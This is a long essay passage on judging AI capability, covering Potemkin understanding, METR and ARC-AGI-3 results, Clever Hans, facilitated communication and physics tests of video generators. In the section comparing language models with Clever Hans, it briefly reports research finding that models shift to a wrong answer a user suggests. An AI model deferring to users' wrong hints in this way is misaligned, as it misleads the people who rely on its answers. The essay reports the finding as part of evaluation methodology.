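The history of the models since then supports the distinction. GPT-4 already wrote fluent prose in 2023, but METR estimates that the longest software tasks it could complete half the time were those that take a person about three and a half minutes. By 2026 the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, some 270 times as long. Judging the two models by their grammar would miss nearly all of this change.

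### Potemkin understanding

A language model that can explain a concept seems to have more than a command of grammar. Teachers routinely ask students for definitions to check their understanding, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether definitions are also evidence of understanding in language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, with f* as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, each of which produces a recognisable pattern of errors. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. Examiners can therefore use a small "keystone" set of questions, chosen so that any human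 interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A machine might misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it could answer every keystone question correctly even though its interpretation differs from f*. The researchers call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could recognise examples, produce an example under set constraints, and edit a text so that it became or ceased to be an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem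 with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised that it didn't.

In two further experiments, the models judged their own output. In the first, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. In the second, each model wrote and answered new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, and then marked the answers.

| Test | Rate reported | Share of cases that went wrong |
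|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Contradicting its own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Marking its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The columns differ because the researchers doubled the error rate on tests where random guessing would be right half the time, so that a score of 1 means no better than chance. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* argues that the doubling looks like a way to inflate the numbers. Doubling is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, but a reader who sees 0.55 could easily think the models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they classified 72% correctly.

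The critic's other objection, that people also show a gap between defining a concept and applying it, is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would combine answers in this way, but they support the claim with examples and did not give people the same tests. One of their examples counts against the claim. Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but rejected this answer when marking it. Many people who know what a cousin is would be confused by the same family tree.

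Their definition also does not allow for the performance errors that everybody makes. It requires f to equal f* everywhere, so a poet who miscounts a syllable once would not count as understanding haikus.

Still, a 40% failure rate after a correct definition is high. On the task of producing examples, the rate ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. For the models tested, a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept.

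All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and some of the latest were trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted its own examples in about 2% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini was worse than GPT-4o at marking its own answers, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. Training in reasoning had made the models more consistent without clearly closing the gap between explaining a concept and using it. The published rates don't show how often the systems of autumn 2026 fail. The benchmark is public, so anyone could run it again, but newer models may have trained on it. A fair test would need new concepts and a group of people to take it as well.

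### Results that fluent writing would not produce

Some tests give no credit for sounding right. The four below differ in what they count against:

| Measure | Result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview | The system only writes plausible text | Heavy training on self-contained software tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games | 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory tools, GPT-6 Astra | The system recalls answers from its training text | Training on many similar games |
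| Machine-checked proofs | Many of 722 manuscripts, an unreleased OpenAI model | The arguments only look correct | Known methods combined through a great deal of search |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% of freelance projects, Manus, October 2025 | High test scores carry over to most paid digital work | Rapid improvement since 2025 |

METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success. In a simple form, the chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)^s), where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, at which the chance is one half, and s is the steepness of the curve. If h is 16 hours and s is 0.9, an illustrative value, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about three and a half hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about six minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with the occasional failures on easy questions that sceptics cite.

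METR's results cannot be explained by models merely sounding capable, because fluent prose does not make a program run. But most of the tasks involve programming and have clear, automatically scored goals, which also makes them the easiest to train on.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tests the ability missing from Chen and colleagues' example of the chess master. Players receive no instructions and must discover each game's rules and aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation published the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

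On the same day, the foundation also tested Astra with software that manages the model's memory using a method OpenAI designed, and Astra scored 99.9%. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies. The higher score suggests that poor note-taking caused much of Astra's shortfall on the other test. Neither score rules out that developers trained their models on thousands of similar games, which would raise Chollet's objection about using data to gain skill. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

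A month after Chen and colleagues declared in *Nature* that the evidence was clear, the models they had in mind could do almost nothing with games that ordinary people work out unaided. The 0.5% score depends on how efficiently a system plays, so it may understate what the models managed, but it is hard to reconcile with an ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks". By September, the claim had become much easier to defend.

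A program called Lean can check a mathematical proof step by step, and it rejects an argument with a gap, however elegant. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a person must confirm that the formal statement matches the result claimed in the manuscript's title.

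Lean also cannot show that a result is new or hard. Researchers who had used AI on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős warned, in remarks quoted at Leiter Reports in February, that four earlier AI solutions had turned out to be in the literature already. Two mathematicians had answered one of the problems in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without noticing. The researchers thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems their own system had solved. Experts have tried and failed for decades to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so a correct proof would be much stronger evidence than solutions to dozens of forgotten Erdős problems.

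The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do many kinds of remote work. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, so the real market may be even harder for AI agents.

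That result is a year old, and models have changed a great deal since. It also weakens Chen and colleagues' claim less than it seems to. A specialist had done each project, and a typical adult who had to design a building, animate an advertisement and mix a song would probably fail nearly all the projects too. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to give the same 240 projects to individual people working outside their trades.

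The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that AI systems can excel at one problem and fail at a similar-looking one. Researchers at Apple, for instance, found that models did much worse on math problems that included irrelevant facts. In a problem about picking kiwis, they added that five were smaller than average. Still, the proofs, games and programs are enough to refute the idea that language models can only sound competent. These results are consistent with either general ability or a large collection of separately trained skills. Telling the two apart requires tasks that nobody has trained the system to do.

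### Changing the test after each success

AI researchers have long joked that AI is whatever machines cannot do yet. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that the joke describes a real fault in reasoning. A critic decides beforehand that a certain kind of being cannot be intelligent, then calls it imitation when the being does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else. Gilestro's examples include Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Boston whose poems many readers refused to accept as evidence of her intelligence.

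Such cases show that people can be stubborn, but not that today's sceptics are wrong about machines. Gilestro accepts that changing the test is sometimes reasonable, and one of the examples shows that critics can improve a test by asking for a better comparison. When GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, OpenAI put it in the top tenth of candidates, and some critics still denied that it could reason about law. In 2024 Eric Martínez recalculated the result and found that the comparison relied on a sitting with many candidates who had failed before. Against a more typical group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and around the middle on the essays.

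Gilestro also describes bumblebees that watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a reward, then rolled the nearest ball themselves. Bees that were only copying would have rolled the ball they had seen moved, so the experiment could distinguish copying from understanding the goal. Sceptics can fairly ask for a harder test if they can say which simpler explanation the old one failed to exclude, but not merely because the machine passed.

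Some sceptics have made testable predictions. One reader at Leiter Reports wrote in February 2026 that there was no reason to expect original proofs from language models. If even a few of OpenAI's checked proofs turn out to be new, that prediction will have failed within eight months. In 2022 Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Their claim is harder to test because they gave no measure of "approximate", and because current models also train on images and on the results of running their own programs, so any success can be attributed to that other training.

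Other standards are measurable but test something other than intelligence. Another reader at Leiter Reports wanted machines to match people while using no more energy and space than a person does. This would be a good test of efficiency, but a system could use far more energy than a person and still prove theorems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a better claim to consistency, because they apply a definition of AGI that predates language models. However, they wrote that correct proofs of Erdős problems did not change their assessment, and they did not specify any proof that would.

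Gilestro proposes that sceptics say what test result would change their minds. Somebody must be able to run the test, the result must count equally as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic must choose the test before seeing the result. If a sceptic denies that machines have consciousness or "true" understanding but expects no difference in what they can do, the sceptic has made no prediction about their abilities and cannot cite their failures as support.

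A sceptic who denies that language models have general capability could commit to giving up that denial if, by a stated date, a model matches the median educated adult on at least eight of ten new tasks. An independent group would design the tasks after the model's training had ended, drawing on fields as different as law, repair manuals, negotiation and an invented science. Adults who had never seen the tasks would get a day for each, and the model would get the same materials and the same standard software on all ten. Judges would mark the results without knowing who produced them.

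Suppose, with invented figures, that a generally capable system would succeed on each of ten tasks with probability 0.9, and a collection of separately trained skills with probability 0.3. If the tasks are different enough for their results to be independent, the first would succeed on at least eight 93% of the time and the second 0.16% of the time, a likelihood ratio of nearly 600. A sceptic who had given general capability a 5% chance should raise it to about 97% if the model reached eight. If it fell short, someone as confident as Chen and colleagues, at say 90%, should drop to about 39%. Chen and colleagues would need to accept the same terms, because they too have said that no single test is definitive and have not specified which failures would change their minds.

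## Clever Hans and facilitated communication

Right answers prove little about a performer if someone else is supplying them. A blind test rules this out by ensuring that nobody who could supply the answer, knowingly or not, knows it. Blind tests in 1904 showed that the horse Clever Hans was getting his answers to arithmetic problems from his questioners. In the 1990s, blind tests of facilitated communication showed that helpers were writing the messages attributed to people who could not speak.

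### A horse that did arithmetic

The horse Clever Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years much as a school teaches children. Visitors could watch for free in a Berlin courtyard, where Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* (1911) that when asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. Hans also seemed able to work out dates, spell the names of objects in a picture and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

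Fraud was hard to believe, because Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. One of them, the explorer Carl Georg Schillings, had arrived as a sceptic. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, investigated whether anyone was using tricks. They split up the task of watching von Osten. One man watched his eyes, another his right hand, and the circus manager his behaviour as a whole, but nobody saw a signal.

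The commission found no trick because there was none. Its report also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", meaning the signs that trainers use. Stumpf still thought an unknown kind of sign was possible, but he expected something like a faint whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager had missed. Many people took the report to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not claimed.

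The commission tried five questions that were partly blind. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten came in and asked Hans to do a sum with it. Hans usually tapped the original number instead of the answer. Von Osten did not know the number, so this was still impressive, but some spectators may have known it. Pfungst thought Hans might have been responding to one of them.

### Pfungst's experiments

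Pfungst and Stumpf began more careful tests that October, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. Pfungst alternated trials in which nobody present knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or stubborn horse. He also fitted Hans with large blinders and compared trials in which Hans could and couldn't see the questioner.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
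|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word among several placards | 100% of 14 trials | 0% of 12 trials |
| Adding two numbers, each whispered by a different person | 94% of 31 trials | 10% of 31 trials |

| Blinder test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Hans saw the questioner | 89% of 56 trials |
| Hans did not see the questioner | 6% of 35 trials |
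| Uncertain whether he saw | 18% of 11 trials |

A horse that could read should have done about equally well whether or not the questioner knew the number. The ordinary demonstrations could not distinguish such a horse from one that watched people, because both would be right about 98% of the time. When nobody knew the number, a horse that watched people would be wrong 92% of the time and a horse that could read only 2%, so a single wrong answer was 46 times as likely to come from a horse that watched people as from one that could read.

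Hans's supporters had already explained such failures by saying that when he noticed a questioner didn't know the answer, he lost respect for him and played pranks. This could account for a failure in any test where the questioner didn't know the answer. But in the blinder test the questioner knew the answer and Hans could hear him, so the explanation didn't apply.

With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Hans could sometimes see round the edge, and Pfungst recorded the doubtful trials separately. If he had counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, Hans would apparently have been right 53% of the time without seeing him. Several observers had been misled in this way.

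Pfungst discovered the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and body slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst had been doing it too, and so had everyone else who got good answers from Hans.

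Pfungst confirmed the explanation by controlling the movements himself. If he bent forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans also tapped faster when Pfungst leaned further forward. Von Osten had leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, so Hans had tapped faster, which looked especially intelligent because he seemed to be trying to finish sooner.

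Pfungst then took the horse's place in a laboratory. He asked 25 people to think of a number while he tapped with his hand and watched for a signal to stop. All but two made the same involuntary movements, which were seldom larger than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was watching for. Honest and intelligent questioners could therefore reveal an answer without noticing.

Von Osten was furious with Hans for failing the blinder tests, but the next day he believed in the horse as firmly as ever. He later forbade further experiments. Stumpf thought von Osten was probably honest. Von Osten had rewarded right answers with bread and carrots for four years, and Hans had learned to watch for the movement that came just before the reward.

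### Typing with a helper's hand

In the 1970s, Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, began using facilitated communication with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. The method later spread to people with autism or intellectual disabilities. A facilitator supports the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points at letters or types. *Perspective: Presuming Autistic Communication Competence*, a defence of the method, explains that the facilitator steadies the movement and restrains impulsive typing, and is meant to withdraw the support as the typist improves.

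People who had never spoken more than a few words began to type full sentences and hold long conversations. Families had often suspected that a child understood more than doctors believed, and the typing seemed to prove it. The method's explanation for why nobody had noticed before was that the person's mind was sound but could not control the body. Clinicians saw the results for themselves and did not always wait for experiments. Education Week (1992) quoted an educator who was comfortable adopting a method before it was validated.

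Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, tested facilitated communication because they expected it to pass. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues published the results in 1993. The study had 12 participants with autism and nine helpers, who all believed in the method. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a critical account of the study, nine of the 12 typists regularly produced full sentences or extended conversations. The helpers told the typists that the purpose was to show that the method was real, and all 12 typed that they agreed to take part. Their parents, guardians or a committee also gave permission.

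The task was to name or describe pictures of familiar objects. A screen allowed the researchers to control what each person saw, and they used three arrangements:

1. Only the typist saw a picture, and the helper supported the typing.
2. Only the typist saw a picture, and the helper could encourage the typist but not touch them.
3. Both saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones, and the helper supported the typing.

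In 180 trials, judges unfamiliar with the method found no clearly correct answer to the typist's picture. When the typist and helper saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were the helper's. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* that the pairs named the typist's picture correctly only when the helper had seen the same one, so the 180 trials apparently exclude those correct answers.

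Typists produced the names of pictures that only their helpers had seen, and Wheeler and his colleagues concluded that the helpers were controlling the typing. The helpers had not known they were doing this, and the results devastated them. Defenders of facilitated communication say that people with autism may struggle to find words under pressure. That could explain blank or garbled answers, but not how a typist could name a picture that only the helper had seen.

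The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues later showed that people can answer a question without realizing that the answer is their own. They asked volunteers to sense a partner's finger movements and press keys on the partner's behalf. The partner heard none of the questions, yet the volunteers gave many correct answers and attributed some of them to the partner. Like Hans's questioners, the volunteers expected a particular answer and helped to produce it.

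Another 1993 study addressed the objection that screens and unfamiliar rooms make typists anxious. According to the abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, Szempruch and Jacobson tested 23 people in their usual settings, with helpers they had chosen and no special equipment. While the helper was out of the room, a researcher showed each person a picture of a familiar object and named it. The helper then returned and supported the typing. Over two days, nobody named or described the objects accurately.

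Two small studies can't rule out that some typists elsewhere were genuine. If one in 20 had been, the chance of finding none would have been 54% among Wheeler's 12 and 17% across both studies. But dozens of other experiments also found that the helpers were writing the messages. A review published in 2018 found no evidence that typists could identify words or objects without their helpers, according to PhillyVoice's *MAHA's treatments for autism* (2026).

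Attributing helpers' words to disabled people did serious harm. Some typed messages contained accusations of sexual abuse against relatives or carers, and innocent people faced charges. Singal (2026), in *The Woody Brown Saga Required A Number Of Institutional Failures*, recalls the case of Anna Stubblefield, a professor who believed that a non-speaking man had consented, through facilitated typing, to a sexual relationship. She pleaded guilty to aggravated criminal sexual contact in 2018, after an appeal court overturned an earlier conviction. Even in ordinary matters such as medication or where to live, the method can replace a disabled person's wishes with the helper's. It also takes up time that the person could spend learning to communicate independently, for example with pictures.

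### The dispute over letter boards

In newer methods, the helper holds a letter board instead of the person's hand. These include the Rapid Prompting Method, which Soma Mukhopadhyay brought to the United States in 2001, and Spelling to Communicate, which Elizabeth Vosseller developed. Helpers can still give cues without physical contact, as Hans's questioners did. They can move the board, prompt the person or decide which touches on the board count.

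WSJ Free Expression's *Is the Rapid Prompting Method a Miracle or Mirage?* cites a 2018 study in which 17% of 535 special education teachers in Tennessee used the Rapid Prompting Method every day. In 2026, supporters on a federal autism panel sought government backing for letter-board training. PhillyVoice reports that Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller have declined to have their methods tested blind. The communication researcher Ralf Schlosser told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that people who promote the methods bear the burden of proof. He and his colleagues searched for studies that tested authorship under the Rapid Prompting Method and found none that met their standards.

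The evidence that persuades families is often like the early evidence for Hans. Skenazy (2026), in *Let Mute Kids Speak*, describes a mother who asked her non-speaking son his name, his brother's name and which celestial body has infinite gravity. He spelled all three answers, including "black hole". The experience overwhelmed her, but she already knew every answer. She would have learned more if someone had shown him a picture while she was out of the room and she had then asked him what it showed.

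Good writing does not show who the author is either. The novel *Upward Bound*, a bestseller in spring 2026, was published under the name of Woody Brown, a man with severe autism who spells on a board while his mother speaks the words. In La Nación's *De no poder comunicarse a publicar una novela*, the novelist Paul Beatty, who taught Brown at Columbia University, praises the book's range of characters and voices. But PhillyVoice reports that the letters viewers could see on television did not match what his mother said. Singal thinks she is the more likely author. Beatty's praise is evidence that a capable writer produced the book, but it does not show whether that writer was Brown or his mother.

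The defenders' best evidence comes from *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020), a study that recorded where nine letter-board users looked as they answered new questions. The users pointed to about one letter a second, rarely misspelled a word, and looked at most letters about half a second before touching them. The timing of their responses also resembled that of fluent typists. If helpers were cueing them, each helper would have had to direct the user to one of 26 letters about once a second, whereas Hans needed only signals to start and stop.

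This makes crude cueing unlikely, but practised pairs may have developed subtler cues. In another laboratory test, Pfungst watched a person's slight head and eye movements to guess which of several ideas, such as "up", "left" or "no", the person had in mind, and he was right 73% of the time. People also look at a letter before touching it whether they chose it themselves or followed a cue. Jaswal and his colleagues did not keep the questions from the helpers, so their results cannot show who chose the letters.

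Jaswal argues in Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* that blind message tests may not suit people who developed so unusually. This is possible, since a clumsy test can hide a real ability. Other defenders object on ethical grounds, and one experienced letter-board user told PhillyVoice that demands for such tests show a lack of respect. But the tests protect disabled people from others speaking for them. Defenders could design a gentler version, at home and over several weeks, as long as the helper did not know the message. A single user who reliably told a helper about things the helper had not seen would refute the claim that no user can do this.

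### What the failures left intact

Pfungst and Wheeler identified a person who might be supplying the answers, kept that person from knowing the correct answer, and checked whether the correct responses continued. They also gave the suspected source different information. Hans tapped 20 when Pfungst had asked for 13, and typists named pictures that only their helpers had seen. These errors are more informative than an ordinary failure because they show where the answers came from.

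Hans could not do arithmetic, but he could read people well enough to respond to movements that experienced observers had missed, at distances of up to three and a half metres. Stumpf went too far when he took the result as support for the old view that animals such as horses cannot form concepts, because von Osten's training had rewarded Hans for watching people and gave him no reason to learn to count. In 2009 Claudia Uller and Jennifer Lewis reported that horses could choose the larger of two small quantities.

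Similarly, a failed message test shows that a person did not write the messages, but not that they cannot read or think. The University of Virginia's *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak* describes a 2024 experiment in which Jaswal's team asked 31 non-speaking autistic people to respond to letters as they lit up. Over half responded faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the sequence was meaningless, as literate people would. Stephen Camarata, an outside expert, told The Transmitter that the study was credible, though it described the participants' language abilities too briefly.

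Predicting the next letter of a familiar sentence is much easier than composing a new one. Jaswal says in Jaswal Lab's *Jaswal et al. (2024)* that the experiment does not test the Rapid Prompting Method. The experiment does suggest that some non-speaking people know more about written language than others realised. Facilitated typing cannot reveal this knowledge, because the helper's spelling hides what the typist can do. *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing to nonspeaking autistic people* (Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, 2026) calls for more research on assisted methods. Blind tests would make that research much more useful.

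### Where language models resemble Hans

Hans and the facilitated typists could answer correctly only when somebody present knew the answer. A language model can work through a long programming task with nobody watching, and a computer can then check whether the program runs. If it runs, involuntary cues cannot explain the success. People can still supply answers through the wording of a question or the model's training text.

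A prompt can give away the answer the user expects. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that suggesting a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by as much as 27%. As in Wheeler's trials with different pictures, the error reveals the influence of the person asking. Newer models may resist such suggestions better, and testers can check by asking the same questions with a correct hint, a wrong hint and no hint.

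A model may also reproduce answers that leaked into its training text. In 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from a programming contest site. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021, but none of ten recent ones. Testing a model on questions written after its training ended is the equivalent of a blind test. AI systems have since passed tests of this kind, including the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Leaked answers are therefore a poor explanation of what the best systems can do, though they may still inflate a particular score.

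Users can also supply an answer by rejecting wrong ones. When Hans made a mistake, his questioner would ask how many units he was off by, and he nearly always corrected himself. A user who knows the answer gives a chatbot similar help by telling it to try again until it is right. On a question with four options, a system that guesses at random without repeating itself will find the right one within three tries 75% of the time. A tester should therefore score the first answer or let the system decide when to stop.

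## Video generators and the physics of what they show

Unlike the people who questioned Clever Hans, who usually knew the right answers, people who watch an AI-generated video rarely have real footage to compare it with, so they judge it by how closely it resembles what a camera would have recorded. In February 2024 OpenAI introduced Sora, a program that generates videos up to a minute long from written descriptions. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called such programs "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". On Sora's launch page, OpenAI (2024) described the ability to simulate the real world as "an important milestone for achieving AGI".

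The evidence came from Sora's clips. People and objects kept their shape as the camera moved, and they often reappeared intact after something had hidden them. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit into a burger left bite marks. Nobody had programmed Sora to do any of this. But OpenAI admitted that Sora got the physics of many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

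Convincing clips of ordinary events do little to show whether a video generator has learned how things move. Developers train these generators to reproduce or continue real footage, and some argue that a generator can do this for a bouncing ball only by learning how balls bounce. But a generator trained on thousands of clips of bouncing balls might reproduce the look of a bounce without being able to predict what an unusual ball would do.

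### Filming the right answer

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested the inference with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They staged 66 small physical events, such as a row of dominoes toppling towards a rubber duck in the middle of the row, and filmed each event twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. Generators had to produce the last five seconds of each clip from either a single frame or up to three seconds of the preceding video, depending on the generator. All but one also received a written description that did not reveal the outcome.

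A program then compared the generated ending with the real one. It checked whether things moved in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount, and how much each pixel's colour differed. It scored the places by dividing the area where both videos showed movement by the area where either did. If the real and generated balls each cross 100 squares of a grid, but only 50 of those squares are the same, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or a third. Two takes of the same real event overlapped by only 68% on average, because dominoes, for example, never fall exactly the same way twice. Motamed and colleagues therefore scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100.

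To measure realism separately, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that can also process video, a real and a generated clip of the same event and asked which was generated. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy near 50% means the generated clips looked real to the model.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Generated clips that Gemini identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, from video | 29.5 | 77.3% |
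| Lumiere, from video | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3, from one frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora, from one frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's clips looked the most realistic, but its physics score was the lowest of the eight versions tested. Across all eight, the correlation between realism and physical accuracy was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. Motamed and colleagues concluded that the two were unrelated, but eight results are too few to show that, since a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.4. A strong positive correlation is still unlikely, so realism is probably not a reliable guide to physical accuracy.

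Sora's score of 10 probably understates what it could do, because it often cut to a new shot when it should have kept the camera still, and the scoring penalises that heavily. Gemini's judgments of realism were also questionable, since the reasons it gave often had nothing to do with the clips. But some failures are obvious without a score. In one test, a burning match was lowered into a glass of water. Every frame of Runway's version was sharp and realistic, but a candle appeared from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and then caught fire.

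### Balls outside the training range

Outsiders can't tell which events were in a commercial generator's training footage. In an earlier study, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (first posted in November 2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own generators from scratch on up to six million simple animations. In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The generator received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to continue the motion.

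For balls whose speed and size were within the training range, the average error in speed was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error of the measuring method itself. Outside that range, it was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and neither more training data nor larger generators reliably reduced it. If a generator had learned that a ball keeps its speed, it should not have done so much worse at an unfamiliar speed.

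The generators had instead imitated the nearest training example. After training on only very slow and very fast balls, they made medium-speed balls speed up or slow down to match the speeds in the training videos. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, they sometimes made a slow ball turn round in the middle of the screen. Kang and colleagues also trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then tested it on blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, it turned the balls into squares and the squares into balls. They compared other pairs of properties and found that the generators gave priority to preserving colour, then size, then speed, then shape.

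Familiar objects in new combinations were easier for the models. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four objects out of a set of eight, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten of these for testing. When the training clips covered only six combinations, people judged 67% of the test clips physically abnormal. When they covered 60, the figure fell to 10%. A standard measure of how closely the frames resembled the correct ones barely reflected this improvement, rising from 0.943 to 0.951.

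These generators were small and trained only on cartoons, so the study shows that accurate motion can come from imitation, but not that Sora's did. A test of a larger system also suggests imitation. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the ground from a scene, a specially trained version of the video model Cosmos often left the objects hanging in the air. The comparison favoured the researchers' own simulator, which represents scenes in three dimensions and handled the change well.

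### Solving mazes by making videos

The best evidence that video generators learn more than appearances comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, three of whom had also worked on Physics-IQ, gave the company's generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction and had it produce a video of the solution. They tried 62 kinds of task, including outlining objects, removing blur and showing whether something would float. Veo 3 had not been specially trained for any of them.

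In one task, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 found a legal path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier. Surface realism can't explain this result, because a circle that slides through a wall can look just as smooth as one that goes around it.

Ten attempts is generous, since a generator with only a 14% chance of success on each attempt could succeed at least once 78% of the time. The Veo service also uses a language model to rewrite users' instructions, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video generator probably solved those itself. On visual analogies that required rotating or reflecting a shape, Veo 3 did worse than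 guessing.

Wiedemer and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, because Veo might do better with a differently drawn maze. That is fair, for the reasons Firestone gave about performance and competence. But a generator could solve mazes and still get gravity wrong, and they judged the physical demonstrations by eye, with twelve videos for each task, without measuring how anything moved.

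### Whether the gap has narrowed

Physical accuracy has improved a great deal. In January 2025 the best Physics-IQ scores were 22.8 from a single frame and 29.5 from video. *Cosmos 3* (2026), from the chip company Nvidia, reports 43.8 and 59.7 for its largest model. The video score rises to 63.4 if a separate program picks the best of several attempts. The Cosmos 3 scores are Nvidia's own results.

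In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that 69 of its 198 prompts were unclear or wrong, and that 59 of the reference clips contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After they corrected these faults, six newer generators scored between 25 and 35 out of 100, and the ranking changed considerably. Sora 2's score with the original prompts fell from 40.6 in October 2025, on a single run, to 15.7 in April 2026. Better prompts raised the later score to 26.5, partly by stopping unwanted camera movement.

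Prompts can also reveal the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if the prompt says an apple falls, nobody can tell whether the generator modelled gravity or just followed the text. According to Rädsch and colleagues, the official single-frame score for Cosmos 3 relied on prompts refined by a language model. But in their own tests of a smaller Cosmos 3 model, expanding the prompts with a language model added only about one point.

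Scores on the corrected benchmark have continued to rise. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reported about 44 from a single frame and 45 from video for specially trained generators. In November, *PhysLoop* (2026) reported 48 for the commercial generator Seedance 2.5, and 52 for a system in which GPT-6 Astra first builds the scene in a physics simulator. The old and corrected scores differed by less than 1.5 points for each of the specially trained generators, so a rough comparison with 2025 is reasonable. The best systems scored less than a third as high as real footage then, and score about half as high now.

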